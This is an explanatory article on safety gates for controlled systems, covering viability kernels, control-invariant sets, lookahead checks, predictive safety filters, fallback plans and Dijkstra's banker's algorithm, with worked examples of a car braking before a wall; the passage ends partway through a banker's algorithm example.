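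If the viability kernel is empty, no gate can keep the system safe forever, wherever it starts. For example, a drone that must stay in the air and can't recharge has an empty kernel, however full its battery is. A better controller can lengthen the flight but can't make it endless. The designer has to change the problem by allowing the drone to land, giving it a way to recharge in flight, or requiring it to stay up only for a fixed time.

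An empty kernel puts a limit on how long the system can last if Bertsekas's compactness condition holds, but not in general, as the example with the chains shows. Compact sets that each contain the next have a point in common unless one of them is empty, and under this condition a common point would be recoverable. So if the kernel is empty, the recursion must leave no states after some finite number of rounds N, and the system fails within N steps from every safe state.

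Even when the kernel is not empty, only a system that starts inside it can be kept safe. Bertsekas called a region "infinitely reachable" if a controller can keep the system there forever from at least one starting state. In the six-state example, the safe set is infinitely reachable, but a system that starts in D will still fail.

### From Nagumo to Aubin

Nagumo's theorem used the contingent cone, a geometrical idea that Georges Bouligand in France and Francesco Severi in Italy had each introduced about ten years earlier, in the early 1930s. Aubin writes that the theorem was "apparently forgotten" and that mathematicians rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years.

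The backward recursion came from control engineering. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) sought a guarantee that would hold even under the worst disturbances, assuming only that each disturbance stays within known bounds. The usual approach at the time was to treat disturbances as random and keep the average error small. The uses they had in mind included chemical plants and spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere.

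They wanted to keep a system inside a *target tube*, which specifies a permitted region for each moment up to a final time. Working backward from the final time, they first found the states one step earlier from which some control reaches the last region, whatever the disturbance. They kept only those that also lay in the region permitted at that moment, then repeated the calculation for the step before. In the 1972 paper, Bertsekas used the same permitted region at every moment and let the final time go to infinity, which raised the question of convergence.

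Aubin began work on viability theory in 1976, inspired by *Chance and Necessity*, a book on evolution by the biologist Jacques Monod. The systems Aubin studied could have many possible velocities in each state, so the theory needed a version of Nagumo's condition that covered them. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* gives an algorithm for finding the kernels of such systems.

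Patrick Saint-Pierre's viability kernel algorithm, which Aubin uses, applies the recursion to continuous systems. It divides time into short steps and replaces the continuous range of states with a grid. Since the next state rarely falls on a grid point, the algorithm expands it into a small region that contains at least one. It then discards grid points in rounds, stopping when a round removes none. Under suitable assumptions, the computed kernels converge to the true one as the grid gets finer and the time steps get shorter.

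## What must a gate check to guarantee safety at every later step?

A gate can keep a system safe forever without checking against the whole viability kernel. It can use any control-invariant set inside the safe set, provided the system starts in that set and the gate has a fallback that keeps it there. A small set like this is often easy to find when the kernel is not. For example, an engineer who trusts only half of a car's braking force can write down the states from which half force is enough to stop in time.

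### The gate theorem

Let C be a set of states inside the safe set K, and let f(x, u, w) be the next state when the system takes action u in state x and the disturbance is w. The gate is given the set of possible disturbances but not the one that will occur. C is control-invariant if every state x in C has at least one available action u that keeps f(x, u, w) in C for every possible w. A fallback for C is a rule that assigns such an action to each state in C.

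At every step, the gate predicts all possible outcomes of the proposed action. If they all lie in C, it approves the action. Otherwise, it applies the fallback.

By the gate theorem, a system that starts in C stays in C forever, so it never breaks a safety rule. The proof is by induction. The system is in C at the start. Suppose it is still in C after n steps. If the gate approves the next proposal, it has checked that every possible outcome lies in C. If the gate applies the fallback, every possible outcome lies in C because the fallback was chosen to ensure this. Either way, the system is in C after n + 1 steps. Every state in C is safe because C lies inside K.

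The proof holds regardless of who or what makes the proposals. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If every training run starts in C, even the worst early attempts cannot cause a failure, because the gate checks them all.

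The car shows why the theorem needs each of its conditions.

- *C lies inside K.* A speed limiter can hold a car at or below 20 m/s forever. But the set of states with a speed of at most 20 m/s includes crashes, so the car can hit the wall without ever leaving it.
- *C is control-invariant.* If C is the whole safe set, the gate is just the next-state check. At 7.5 metres and 15 m/s, it has no action to fall back on.
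- *The system starts in C.* If someone switches the gate on when the car is 25 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the car will crash whatever the gate does.
- *The gate checks every possible outcome.* From 45 metres and 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² keeps the car recoverable, but braking at 3 m/s² does not. Suppose that the driver proposes 4 m/s² and that ice on the next stretch might take 1 m/s² off the braking. A gate that checks only the likely outcome would approve a possible dead end. A gate that checks both would insist on full braking, which is enough even on the ice.
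- *The fallback stays in C.* Suppose that the gate responds to a bad command by cutting the engine, so that the car coasts. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, it rightly refuses the accelerator, but a second of coasting takes the car to 25 metres, which is a dead end.

### The most permissive gate

The theorem has a converse. Suppose that a gate of any design guarantees permanent safety from a given starting state. The gate must then keep the system safe forever from every state the system can reach under it, so each of those states is recoverable and therefore belongs to the viability kernel.

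If there are disturbances, the kernel must contain only the states from which some way of acting keeps the system safe whatever the disturbances are. Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues call this the *discriminating kernel* in *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems* (2013).

A gate that guarantees permanent safety can therefore never approve an action that might take the system out of the kernel. A gate that uses the kernel itself as C approves every other action, so it is the most permissive gate that can give this guarantee.

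Oh and colleagues prove the same for systems with random outcomes, where permanent safety means avoiding failure with probability 1.

When a permissive gate allows several safe actions, a designer can choose the one that uses the least energy or the one closest to what a human operator asked for, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. The designer has the same choice when the gate refuses a proposal, since the replacement can be any action that keeps the system in C. Switching to the fallback only at the boundary of C interferes least often. But *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* warns that this can make the motion erratic if the proposer keeps steering back towards the boundary, because control then switches back and forth between the proposer and the fallback. Gates that adjust the proposal gradually as the system nears the boundary avoid some of this, but they intervene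 earlier.

### What a smaller set costs

For the engineer who trusts only half of the car's braking force, C consists of the states in which the car is at least v²/5 metres from the wall, and the fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s². The car starts 105 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the driver proposes to coast. The gate approves the first second of coasting, which takes the car to 85 metres. It refuses the next, because the car would be 65 metres from the wall and would need 80 to stop at half force. A gate using the kernel would approve two more seconds of coasting, to 65 metres and then to 45. Both gates prevent the crash, but the one with the smaller set refuses some harmless actions.

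*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) notes that the regions engineers can prove safe are often much smaller than they need to be, especially when the controls are weak. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares gates in this respect by the set of states in which each one leaves the proposal unchanged. The larger this set is, the less often the gate interferes.

A gate's refusals can also limit how well the system does its job. Oh and colleagues prove that a system with a gate based on the kernel can still perform as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The gate replaces only unsafe proposals, and always with safe actions, so a learning program can still do anything that a safe policy could do. If C is smaller than the kernel, this argument no longer holds, because the best safe policy may rely on an action that the gate refuses.

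They tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding pillars and walls in one task, and drive fast around a circle inside a square of walls in the other. One gate simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and approved the action only if the robot could then safely slow almost to a stop. With this gate, the robot committed no violations in five training runs on each task. It earned about as much reward as ungated robots on the goal task and significantly more on the circle task. Another gate, which used a neural network to estimate which states were recoverable, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two ungated training methods.

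Both gates only approximated the kernel, so the theorem's guarantee about reward did not strictly apply to them. The experiment suggests that an approximate gate can be permissive enough in practice, at least on these two tasks.

### The time between checks

A real gate takes time to check a proposed action, and the system keeps moving while it does. Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the driver proposes to coast, and the gate takes 0.3 seconds to refuse and apply the brakes. The car covers 6 metres in that time, which leaves 39 of the 40 metres it needs to stop. Although refusing was correct, the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

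The gate has to predict where the system will be when its decision takes effect, and it must have a fallback ready by then. If it searches for a safe action from scratch at every check, it may not finish in time. It can avoid this by keeping a safe sequence of actions from the previous check. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) proves by induction that a gate of this type keeps the system safe permanently, because each step passes a safe sequence on to the next.

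A gate that predicts only the state at the next check can also miss a failure between checks. If checks are one second apart, a car travelling at 20 m/s could be 10 metres in front of a fence at one check, with a predicted position 10 metres beyond it at the next. Both positions are allowed, but the car would have to go through the fence to get from one to the other. The gate needs to establish that every state along the way lies in K and that the state at the next check lies in C.

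Mitchell and colleagues studied controllers that read the state at regular intervals and hold their action constant between readings. In one example, a point falls at 1 unit per second through a Y-shaped region. Every 2 seconds, the controller sets the point's sideways speed, up to 1 unit per second in either direction. The arms of the Y slope at 45 degrees, so a point in the right arm must move left at full speed to stay inside, and must stop moving sideways when it reaches the stem.

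If the point is 1 unit above the stem at a check, it reaches the stem after a second and leaves it on the far side before the controller can act again. If the point is 4 units above the stem at a check, it reaches the stem exactly when a check is due and can stay inside forever. On the way, it also passes 1 unit above the stem, but that position is not a dead end this time because the point is halfway between two checks and the right action is already in force.

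Their algorithm discards both starting points. It requires the system to stay in the shrinking set of remaining states throughout each interval, not only at the checks. It therefore rejects more states than necessary, but never accepts one from which the system can't be kept safe. This guarantee applies to the theoretical method, but not to the numerical version they ran, which uses approximations.

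Longer intervals make a system harder to keep safe. In another of their examples, the effect of the control reverses every half unit of distance, so an action that slows the system can soon start to speed it up. The system became less controllable as the interval increased from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1 time unit.

In some states, the gate does not need to examine the action. Mitchell and colleagues compute the states from which the system stays within the recoverable region until the next check, whatever the controller does. Suppose the car's maximum acceleration is 3 m/s². From 20 m/s, a second of full acceleration covers 21.5 metres and brings the car to 23 m/s, from which it needs 52.9 metres to stop. So if the car starts that second at least 74.4 metres from the wall, the gate can let the driver do anything until the second is over.

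### Several rules and several gates

If two sets are control-invariant, so is their union. Each state in the union belongs to at least one of the two sets, and the fallback for that set keeps the system in that set. The same reasoning works for any number of sets, so a largest control-invariant set exists. As *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) points out, there may be no largest one of a particular shape, such as an ellipse, because the union of two ellipses is usually not an ellipse.

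Ong and colleagues use unions for spacecraft whose thrusters are so weak that engineers can prove only small regions safe. A gate built for one region would confine the spacecraft to that region, so they use a gate for the union, which lets the spacecraft pass from one region into another. In simulations of pointing a spacecraft and holding its position, this greatly enlarged the region in which it could operate.

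The intersection of two control-invariant sets need not be control-invariant. Suppose a business has £600 in its account on the evening a £500 tax bill is due. One rule requires it to pay its taxes on time, and another requires it to keep a balance of at least £200. Paying would leave £100, which breaks the balance rule, and not paying would break the tax rule. The state is therefore a dead end under the two rules together, even though it is recoverable under each one separately.

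Separate gates would also let the business get into this position. Suppose it had £750 that morning and proposed to spend £150 on furniture, leaving £600. A gate for the tax rule would approve because £600 covers the bill, and a gate for the balance rule would approve because £600 is more than £200. But the business needs £700 to satisfy both rules that evening, so a gate that checked both rules together would refuse.

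To guarantee several rules at once, a designer must first intersect their safe sets and then look for a control-invariant set inside the intersection. If the designer instead computes a kernel for each rule and intersects the kernels, the result can include states from which no sequence of controls keeps all the rules.

Gates combine safely if refusing an action is harmless under every rule, because doing nothing then breaks none of them. But together they can still bring work to a halt. Suppose one gate allows a payment only after someone has filed the invoice, and another allows filing only after the payment. The work could be finished under either gate alone, but not under both. In modular supervisory control, a branch of engineering, separate controllers block events in a system such as a production line. Designers have to test whether controllers that each work properly alone conflict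 in this way.

For robots, many gates use a *barrier function*, a numerical score that is zero or more inside C, and refuse actions that would lower the score too fast. In a large class of systems, each score puts a condition on the action u of the form

c + d·u ≥ 0,

where c and d depend on the state. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call several conditions *compatible* in a state if a single action satisfies all of them.

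The conditions on u are incompatible exactly when they can be multiplied by weights of zero or more and added so that the terms in u cancel and the total is negative. For example, u ≥ 3 and u ≤ 1 can be written as −3 + u ≥ 0 and 1 − u ≥ 0. With weights of 1, they add up to −2 ≥ 0, which is impossible.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the conditions are always compatible in problems where each of several quantities, such as a drone's height and sideways position, must stay between two limits and the controls can steer each quantity independently. But the proof assumes that the controls can be as strong as necessary, so it doesn't cover the main cause of dead ends. Real motors have limits, and *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that a gate may be able to satisfy a condition on the state and a limit on the controls separately but not at the same time.

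### Several agents

When several agents share a space, each pair has its own rule against colliding. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) starts from the states in which two agents can keep their distance forever if both cooperate. With a third agent nearby, steering away from one can mean steering into another, so a state can be safe for every pair considered alone and still lead to an unavoidable collision within the group. Control engineers call the region of such states a *leaky corner*. According to Choi and colleagues, nobody knew how to identify leaky corners without redoing the whole calculation for all the agents together, which is impractical for every combination that might meet.

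Airliners avoid the problem because earlier traffic planning normally limits each conflict to two aircraft, as their onboard collision-avoidance systems assume. Choi and colleagues wanted a substitute for that planning in skies crowded with air taxis, so they used reinforcement learning to train agents to avoid situations where conflicts between more than two are likely. When such a situation arises anyway, each agent's gate deals with the most urgent neighbour. In experiments with small drones and simulations of dense air traffic, this significantly reduced conflicts with little loss of efficiency. But a gate that handles one pair at a time cannot guarantee the safety of three agents, so the method still depends on how well the agents have learned to avoid crowding.

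The pairwise calculation also relies on both agents cooperating. If one agent may not help, the other's gate has to treat the first agent's movements as a disturbance, and fewer states are recoverable.

### Safe but stuck

Conflicting rules can also leave agents in gridlock, where they don't collide but can't make progress. The gate theorem doesn't prevent this. If C contains only the state in which the car is parked 10 metres from the wall, a gate can guarantee permanent safety by never letting the car move.

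A system can get stuck even when C is large. Suppose a robot always heads straight for its goal and an obstacle is directly in the way. If the gate removes only the part of each command that points into the obstacle, it removes the whole command once the robot reaches the obstacle, and the robot stops. In one simulation from *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a controller and its gate together created two such stopping points on the boundary of the safe set. One of them attracted the system from a whole region of starting states. Further training changed the commands the controller proposed, and every simulated path then reached the target.

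Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to build freedom of movement into the set itself. Solanki, van Beers and colleagues (2024), in *A novel algorithmic approach to obtaining maneuverable control-invariant sets*, define a *maneuver set* as a control-invariant set in which the system can get from any state to any other within a given time, without leaving the set. Their algorithm has three steps:

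1. Choose a region L and a time T.
2. Keep the states that the system can reach from L within T and from which it can also get back to L within T.
3. Remove every state from which disturbances can force the system out of the remaining set within T, whatever the controls do.

The system should then be able to travel between any two of the remaining states through L within 2T. In the computed example, a simplified car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can steer but never stop. L was a circle of radius 1 metre, with the car facing in any direction, and T was 5 seconds.

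This is the right aim for a gate that has to be useful, but the proof has gaps. It shows that some steering keeps the car in the set and some steering takes it to L, but not that the same steering does both. It also assumes that the car can reach its destination from wherever it enters L, but the destination may be reachable only from another part of L. The guarantee of staying in the set holds only for the time T, not permanently. The simulation follows one car that stays in the set for 5 seconds, which does not test whether it can move freely between states.

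Even a set with full freedom of movement only keeps a goal within reach, and the system may never go there. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) considers rules such as "stay on the road until you reach the depot" and uses a gate that refuses any action after which the rule could no longer be satisfied. If the rule has no deadline, a vehicle can drive around forever with the depot always within reach, and the gate never intervenes. The paper's guarantee therefore covers rules with an "until" only if they set a time limit. With a limit, a vehicle that keeps delaying eventually reaches a point where any further delay would make it late, and the gate then allows only actions that still let it reach the depot on time.

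## Is looking a fixed number of steps ahead enough?

The next-state check covers only one step, so an obvious remedy is to check more steps. In the *n-step check*, the gate approves an action if it leads to a safe state from which the system can stay safe for n more steps. With n = 0, this is the next-state check.

An action passes the n-step check exactly when it leads to a state in Kₙ, the set left after n rounds of the backward recursion. These sets can only shrink as n grows, but each contains the whole viability kernel.

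The n-step check therefore never refuses an action that leads to a recoverable state. But if Kₙ is larger than the kernel, the extra states are dead ends from which the system can take more than n steps to fail, and the gate lets the system enter them.

### One metre short

Suppose the car is 199 metres from the wall at 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the driver wants to coast for a second. That would leave the car 159 metres from the wall, but stopping from 40 m/s takes 160 metres and eight seconds of full braking.

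| Seconds of full braking | Speed | Distance to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m/s | 159 m |
| 1 | 35 m/s | 121.5 m |
| 2 | 30 m/s | 89 m |
| 3 | 25 m/s | 61.5 m |
| 4 | 20 m/s | 39 m |
| 5 | 15 m/s | 21.5 m |
| 6 | 10 m/s | 9 m |
| 7 | 5 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 8 | – | in the wall |

The car survives seven steps and fails on the eighth, and gentler braking would only make it crash sooner. The state at 159 metres is therefore in K₇ but not in K₈. A gate that checks seven or fewer steps ahead approves the coasting, although the car had 39 metres to spare before it coasted.

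At its next decision, the seven-step gate rejects every action because they all lead out of K₇. The crash is still more than seven seconds away, but the gate can no longer prevent it. Even with full braking, the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

The size of the error depends on the lookahead. For a car arriving at 40 m/s, the limits are as follows.

| Steps of lookahead | Shortest distance the gate approves | Speed at the wall if the car then brakes fully |
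|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 40 m/s |
| 2 | 70 m | 30 m/s |
| 4 | 120 m | 20 m/s |
| 6 | 150 m | 10 m/s |
| 7 | 157.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 8 | 160 m | the car stops in time |

### When a fixed horizon is long enough

Eight steps are enough for this car if it can never go faster than 40 m/s. It can then stop within eight seconds if it has enough room, so K₈ is the kernel and further rounds discard nothing. In general, an n-step check is exact if the recursion reaches its fixed point by round n. The six-state example in the section on the kernel needs three steps.

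The number of steps needed depends on the system. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car takes 16 seconds to stop from 40 m/s, so the gate has to look 16 steps ahead. If the gate makes ten decisions a second, it needs 160 steps to cover the same time. If the car has no top speed, no fixed number is enough, because a fast enough car can go that many steps without crashing and still crash later.

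Engineers generally don't know how long the horizon must be, and a long enough horizon may take too long to compute with (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023, *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*). One way to find the necessary length is to run the recursion until it stops, but that amounts to computing the kernel.

A finite horizon can also be enough when the task ends. Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues (2012), in *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets*, studied the automatic delivery of a muscle relaxant. They approximated the set of states from which a pump can keep the drug's effect within bounds for a 30-minute operation. A gate for this task has to look ahead to the end of the operation, which is 30 minutes at the start and 10 minutes when 10 remain. If it always looked only five minutes ahead, it could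 make the same mistake as the seven-step gate.

### Why a plan can disappear

Many controllers look a fixed number of steps ahead. In *model predictive control*, the controller plans its next N actions, carries out only the first, measures the new state and plans again. The horizon moves forward one step each time, so every new plan has to cover a step that the old plan did not.

That extra step may be impossible. At 159 metres and 40 m/s, a controller with a seven-step horizon finds a valid plan, which is to brake fully throughout. A second later, the car is at 121.5 metres and 35 m/s, as the controller predicted. But no seven-step plan is valid from there, because the seventh step would take the car into the wall.

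A controller is *recursively feasible* if this can't happen. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) defines the property as a guarantee that if the planning problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step.

The standard way to obtain it is to add a condition on where the plan ends. The last planned state must lie in a *terminal set*, C, which is a control-invariant set inside the safe set. Suppose the current plan consists of the actions u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ and ends in a state x_N in C. The controller carries out u₀. At the next step, it can construct a new plan as follows:

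- It keeps the remaining actions, u₁ to u_N₋₁, which still lead safely to x_N.
- It adds one action that keeps the system in C. Such an action exists because C is control-invariant.

The new plan again has N actions, stays safe and ends in C. By the same argument, a plan exists at every later step, though the controller may choose a better one. The argument assumes that the system moves exactly as the model predicts.

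The states from which such a plan exists form a control-invariant set, because the plan's first action leads to a state that has one too. The gate theorem therefore applies, and a gate can use this set without anyone having computed it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes this as solving a planning problem at every step instead of computing a large set in advance.

### What the terminal set costs

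With a terminal set, a short horizon makes the gate too strict instead of too lenient. Derajić notes that for a robot that can stand still among fixed obstacles, the simplest terminal set is the set of collision-free states at zero speed. If the car's gate uses this set and plans four steps ahead, it rejects any action that leaves the car above 20 m/s, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead, because the car could not stop within four seconds.

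A larger terminal set helps. Suppose C contains the states from which half the braking force is enough to stop the car in time. At 40 m/s, the car is in C if it is at least 320 metres from the wall. With a four-step plan, the gate can accept the car at 200 metres. Four seconds of full braking take 120 metres and slow the car to 20 m/s, and it can then stop in the remaining 80 metres at half force. Six steps lower the limit to 170 metres, and eight lower it to 160, the true limit. Because the limit never falls below 160 metres, the gate admits no dead ends at any horizon. Without a terminal set, the limit rises to 160 metres from below as the horizon grows, so the gate admits dead ends at every horizon shorter than eight steps.

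The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) likewise recommends a large terminal set, because a small one reduces the number of states from which the controller can start. But a large set is harder to find. Derajić warns that a terminal set computed for one environment may be wrong in another, since it depends on where the obstacles are. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to construct the set as it moves.

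### The predictive safety filter

A *predictive safety filter* is a gate that tests each proposal by planning in this way. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for programs that learn by trial and error. In its simplest form, which assumes an accurate model, it works as follows:

1. The filter reads the current state and the proposed action.
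2. It searches for a plan of N actions that keeps every predicted state safe, stays where the model is reliable and ends in the terminal set. Among these plans, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the proposal.
3. It applies that first action. If a valid plan can begin with the proposal itself, the proposal goes through unchanged.
4. If no plan of N actions exists, the filter accepts a plan that is one step shorter. The unused part of the previous plan is always available for this.
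5. If the full search keeps failing, the plans get shorter until the system is in the terminal set. A control rule known in advance then takes over.

The last two steps are there because Wabersich and Zeilinger don't require the terminal set to be control-invariant. The known rule must keep the system safe when it starts from any state in the set, but it may let the system leave the set.

They tested a version with margins for model error on a simulated pendulum. A learning program had to swing the pendulum from hanging straight down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180, using a motor of limited strength. The angle had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so it could overshoot the top by at most 5 degrees. In the terminal set, the pendulum was within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and turned at no more than 30 degrees a second, and the known rule was to apply no force. The weaker condition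 is useful here because a pendulum that is at the edge of this set and still moving outward briefly leaves it.

The filter planned 20 steps ahead. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, the program had brought the pendulum upright without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margins by running simulations, so the test illustrates the theorem but doesn't show that its conditions held exactly.

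Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tried the method on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 centimetres wide. Their filter planned 60 steps ahead and made 80 decisions a second, so it looked about three-quarters of a second ahead. Its terminal set contained states where the car moved forward at close to a steady speed near the middle of the track, so its plans did not have to end with the car stopped.

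A person drove the car with a joystick and sometimes deliberately failed to turn at corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter corrected the steering and throttle and kept the car on the track. It did the same for a neural network that was learning to imitate an expert controller. In the first round of training, the filter intervened repeatedly as the network started to cut corners. By the fifth round, the filter made almost no major corrections.

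The guarantee did not strictly cover these runs. Tearle and colleagues had shown only that the car could stay in the terminal set while the curvature of the track was constant, and the curvature changed abruptly where segments met. They also made the track limits and the terminal condition *soft*, so the planner could violate them at a high penalty. The planner therefore always returned a plan, but the plan was not guaranteed to be safe.

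Errors in the model cause a similar problem. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor ones can leave the filter without a valid plan. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution and guides the system back towards states where the original problem has one. With a learned model, a planner may also find a plan that works only because the model is wrong. To guard against this, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, train several networks and allow plans only where the networks' predictions agree closely enough.

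### Leaving out the terminal set

Because terminal sets are hard to find, many controllers omit them. Lunardi and colleagues measured the effect of this omission on a simulated robot arm with three joints, whose target lay close to the limit of one joint. Each controller planned 0.175 seconds ahead, in 35 steps of 5 milliseconds, and started from the same 100 positions. The terminal set came from a neural network that estimated how fast the arm could move in each position and still stop in time.

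| Controller | Completed | Safely aborted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 69 | – | 31 |
| Soft terminal condition | 69 | – | 31 |
| Soft condition, with an emergency stop | 70 | 11 | 19 |
| Strict condition, with an emergency stop | 70 | 8 | 22 |
| Receding condition, with an emergency stop | 77 | 18 | 5 |

The soft condition alone did not change the number of failures. Failures fell when the controller responded to a violation of the condition by stopping the arm. Even then, the controller with the strict condition failed 22 times, because the learned set was an approximation and was not guaranteed to be control-invariant. A larger safety margin around the learned set reduced the failures of the three controllers with an emergency stop to 8, 9 and 3, but the other two still failed 31 times each.

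The receding condition works better with an imperfect set. If a plan passes through the set at some future moment, the next plan must pass through it at that same moment, which is now one step closer. When a new plan also ends in the set, the condition moves back towards the end of the horizon. Lunardi and colleagues prove that this controller is recursively feasible if the system can always return to the set within N steps of leaving it, without failing on the way. Ordinary control-invariance requires a return within one step.

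These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed that the receding controller's emergency stop would be ready in time. Computing the stop took up to 80 milliseconds, but the controller had only one 5-millisecond step in which to do it.

In the follow-up, Fontanari and colleagues solved many planning problems in parallel, each requiring the arm to be in the set at a different step, and used the plan that met this requirement at the latest step. They ran each controller 500 times at each safety margin, and the version without a terminal set always completed fewer tasks and failed more often than the parallel one. The parallel controller's failure rate fell from 13.4% to 1.8% as the margin rose from 2% to 15%. The researchers again assumed that an emergency stop could be computed faster than they could yet compute it.

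Other systems do well without a terminal set. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) tested a filter without one in 100 simulated parking scenarios. The car reached a parking space in 98 of them with a 10-step horizon and in 99 with a 20-step horizon, and it never collided. But in their model the filter sets the car's speed directly, anywhere from 0 to 3 m/s, so the car can stop almost at once. If it can get through the next tenth of a second without a collision, it can stand still forever. The recursion for this car reaches its fixed point after one round, so ten steps are more than enough. A car with realistic brakes would need a longer lookahead or a terminal set.

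A controller can also satisfy a terminal condition without being required to. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, consider controllers that steer a system to a target state at the lowest total cost, where each step costs more the further the system is from the target. These controllers give extra weight to the last part of the plan, and they are known to work within a region around the target. Perez and colleagues prove that if the main part of the best plan ends outside this region, then all of that part lies outside it, so every step has a high cost. The best plan must therefore reach the region if its total cost is below a certain threshold.

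The controller is recursively feasible from every state that has such a plan. Increasing the weight on the last part adds states to this set, but only states from which the system can reach the region within the main part of the horizon. An explicit terminal condition would cover the same states.

This method doesn't carry over directly to a gate. It works because a low objective value implies that the plan gets close to the target. A predictive safety filter instead minimises the change to the proposed action, and that change can be zero even when the plan ends one step from the wall.

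## Can a gate rely on an escape plan?

A predictive safety filter searches for a new plan at every step. If the designer chooses a fallback in advance, the gate can skip the search and only predict where that fallback would lead. The gate approves an action if switching to the fallback afterward would keep the system safe and bring it to a state where it can stay safe permanently.

For the car, the obvious fallback is full braking, and the permanently safe states are those where the car has stopped in front of the wall. If the car is 65 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the driver proposes to coast for a second, the gate simulates a second of coasting followed by full braking. The simulated car stops in time, so the gate approves. When the driver proposes to coast for another second, the simulated car hits the wall, so the gate refuses and applies the real brakes. The gate runs one simulation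 per decision and doesn't need to compute the viability kernel.

### Why a refusal can be mistaken

Let C be a control-invariant set of safe states, such as the states where the car is stopped. Let B be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the system in the safe set and brings it to C within some fixed number of steps. B includes C.

Every state in B is recoverable because the system can follow the fallback until it reaches C and then take actions that keep it in C. It never leaves the safe set, which is all the definition requires.

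B is also control-invariant. After one step of the fallback, the remaining steps still lead safely to C, just as the rest of a plan that ends in a terminal set still leads safely to that set. The gate theorem therefore applies to B, provided the fallback works for every disturbance that could occur.

A failed simulation proves much less, because a different fallback might have worked. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a pallet on a wide, otherwise empty road. If the gate's only fallback is braking, it rejects every state with the car less than 40 metres from the pallet. But if the tyres can also accelerate the car sideways at 5 m/s², the car moves 2.5 metres to the side in one second, enough to clear the pallet. It travels 20 metres forward in that second, so it can swerve around the pallet from 20 metres away. It can then straighten out and brake on the empty road.

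A gate that simulates both manoeuvres, and approves an action if either succeeds, also admits the states between 20 and 40 metres. Adding a fallback can only enlarge the set of states the gate admits, but it requires another simulation. With a bad fallback, the set can be tiny. For example, if the car's only fallback were coasting, the gate would never let it move towards the wall.

### The banker's algorithm

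In an operating system, the escape plan can be an order in which to serve the programs. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described this in *Cooperating sequential processes*, a monograph from the 1960s. Running programs, called *processes*, borrow units of a shared resource, such as pages of memory or tape drives. Each process declares in advance the most units it will hold at once. It may keep everything it has borrowed until it finishes, but if it gets the units it requests, it finishes in a finite time and returns them all.

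Two processes can then block each other, each waiting for units that the other holds. Dijkstra called this the "deadly embrace", and programmers now call it a *deadlock*. The system can escape only by killing a process and throwing away its work, which Dijkstra ruled out.

In Dijkstra's example, a computer has 100 pages of memory. One process may need up to 80 pages and holds 40, and another may need up to 60 and holds 20, so 40 are free. Each process now requests one more page. If the system grants the first process's request, 39 pages are free and that process may need 39 more, so it can still finish. If the system also grants the second request, 38 pages are free and each process may need 39 more, so neither can finish if both ask for their full amount before returning anything.

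A simple way to prevent this is to run processes together only if their combined maximum needs don't exceed the total number of pages. These two needs add up to 140 pages, so one process would have to wait until the other finished. Dijkstra considered this rule safe but needlessly restrictive, because it sets aside each process's maximum for its whole run.

The *banker's algorithm* is less strict. Before granting a request, it pretends to have granted it and looks for an order in which every process could finish:

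1. It finds a process whose remaining need is no larger than the number of free units.
2. It assumes that this process finishes and returns everything it holds.
3. It repeats the search among the remaining processes, with the larger number of free units.

If every process gets a turn, the system grants the request. If the search gets stuck, the process has to wait.

The lecture notes in NYU's *Operating Systems* give a case with 22 units and three processes, X, Y and Z.

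| | Holds now | May still need | Holds if Z gets two units | May then still need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Z | 10 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Free units | 6 | | 4 | |

At the moment, X, Y and Z can all finish. X can finish with 2 of the 6 free units, then return them along with the unit it already held, which leaves 7 free. Y then needs at most 6 and leaves 12 free when it finishes, and Z needs at most 9.

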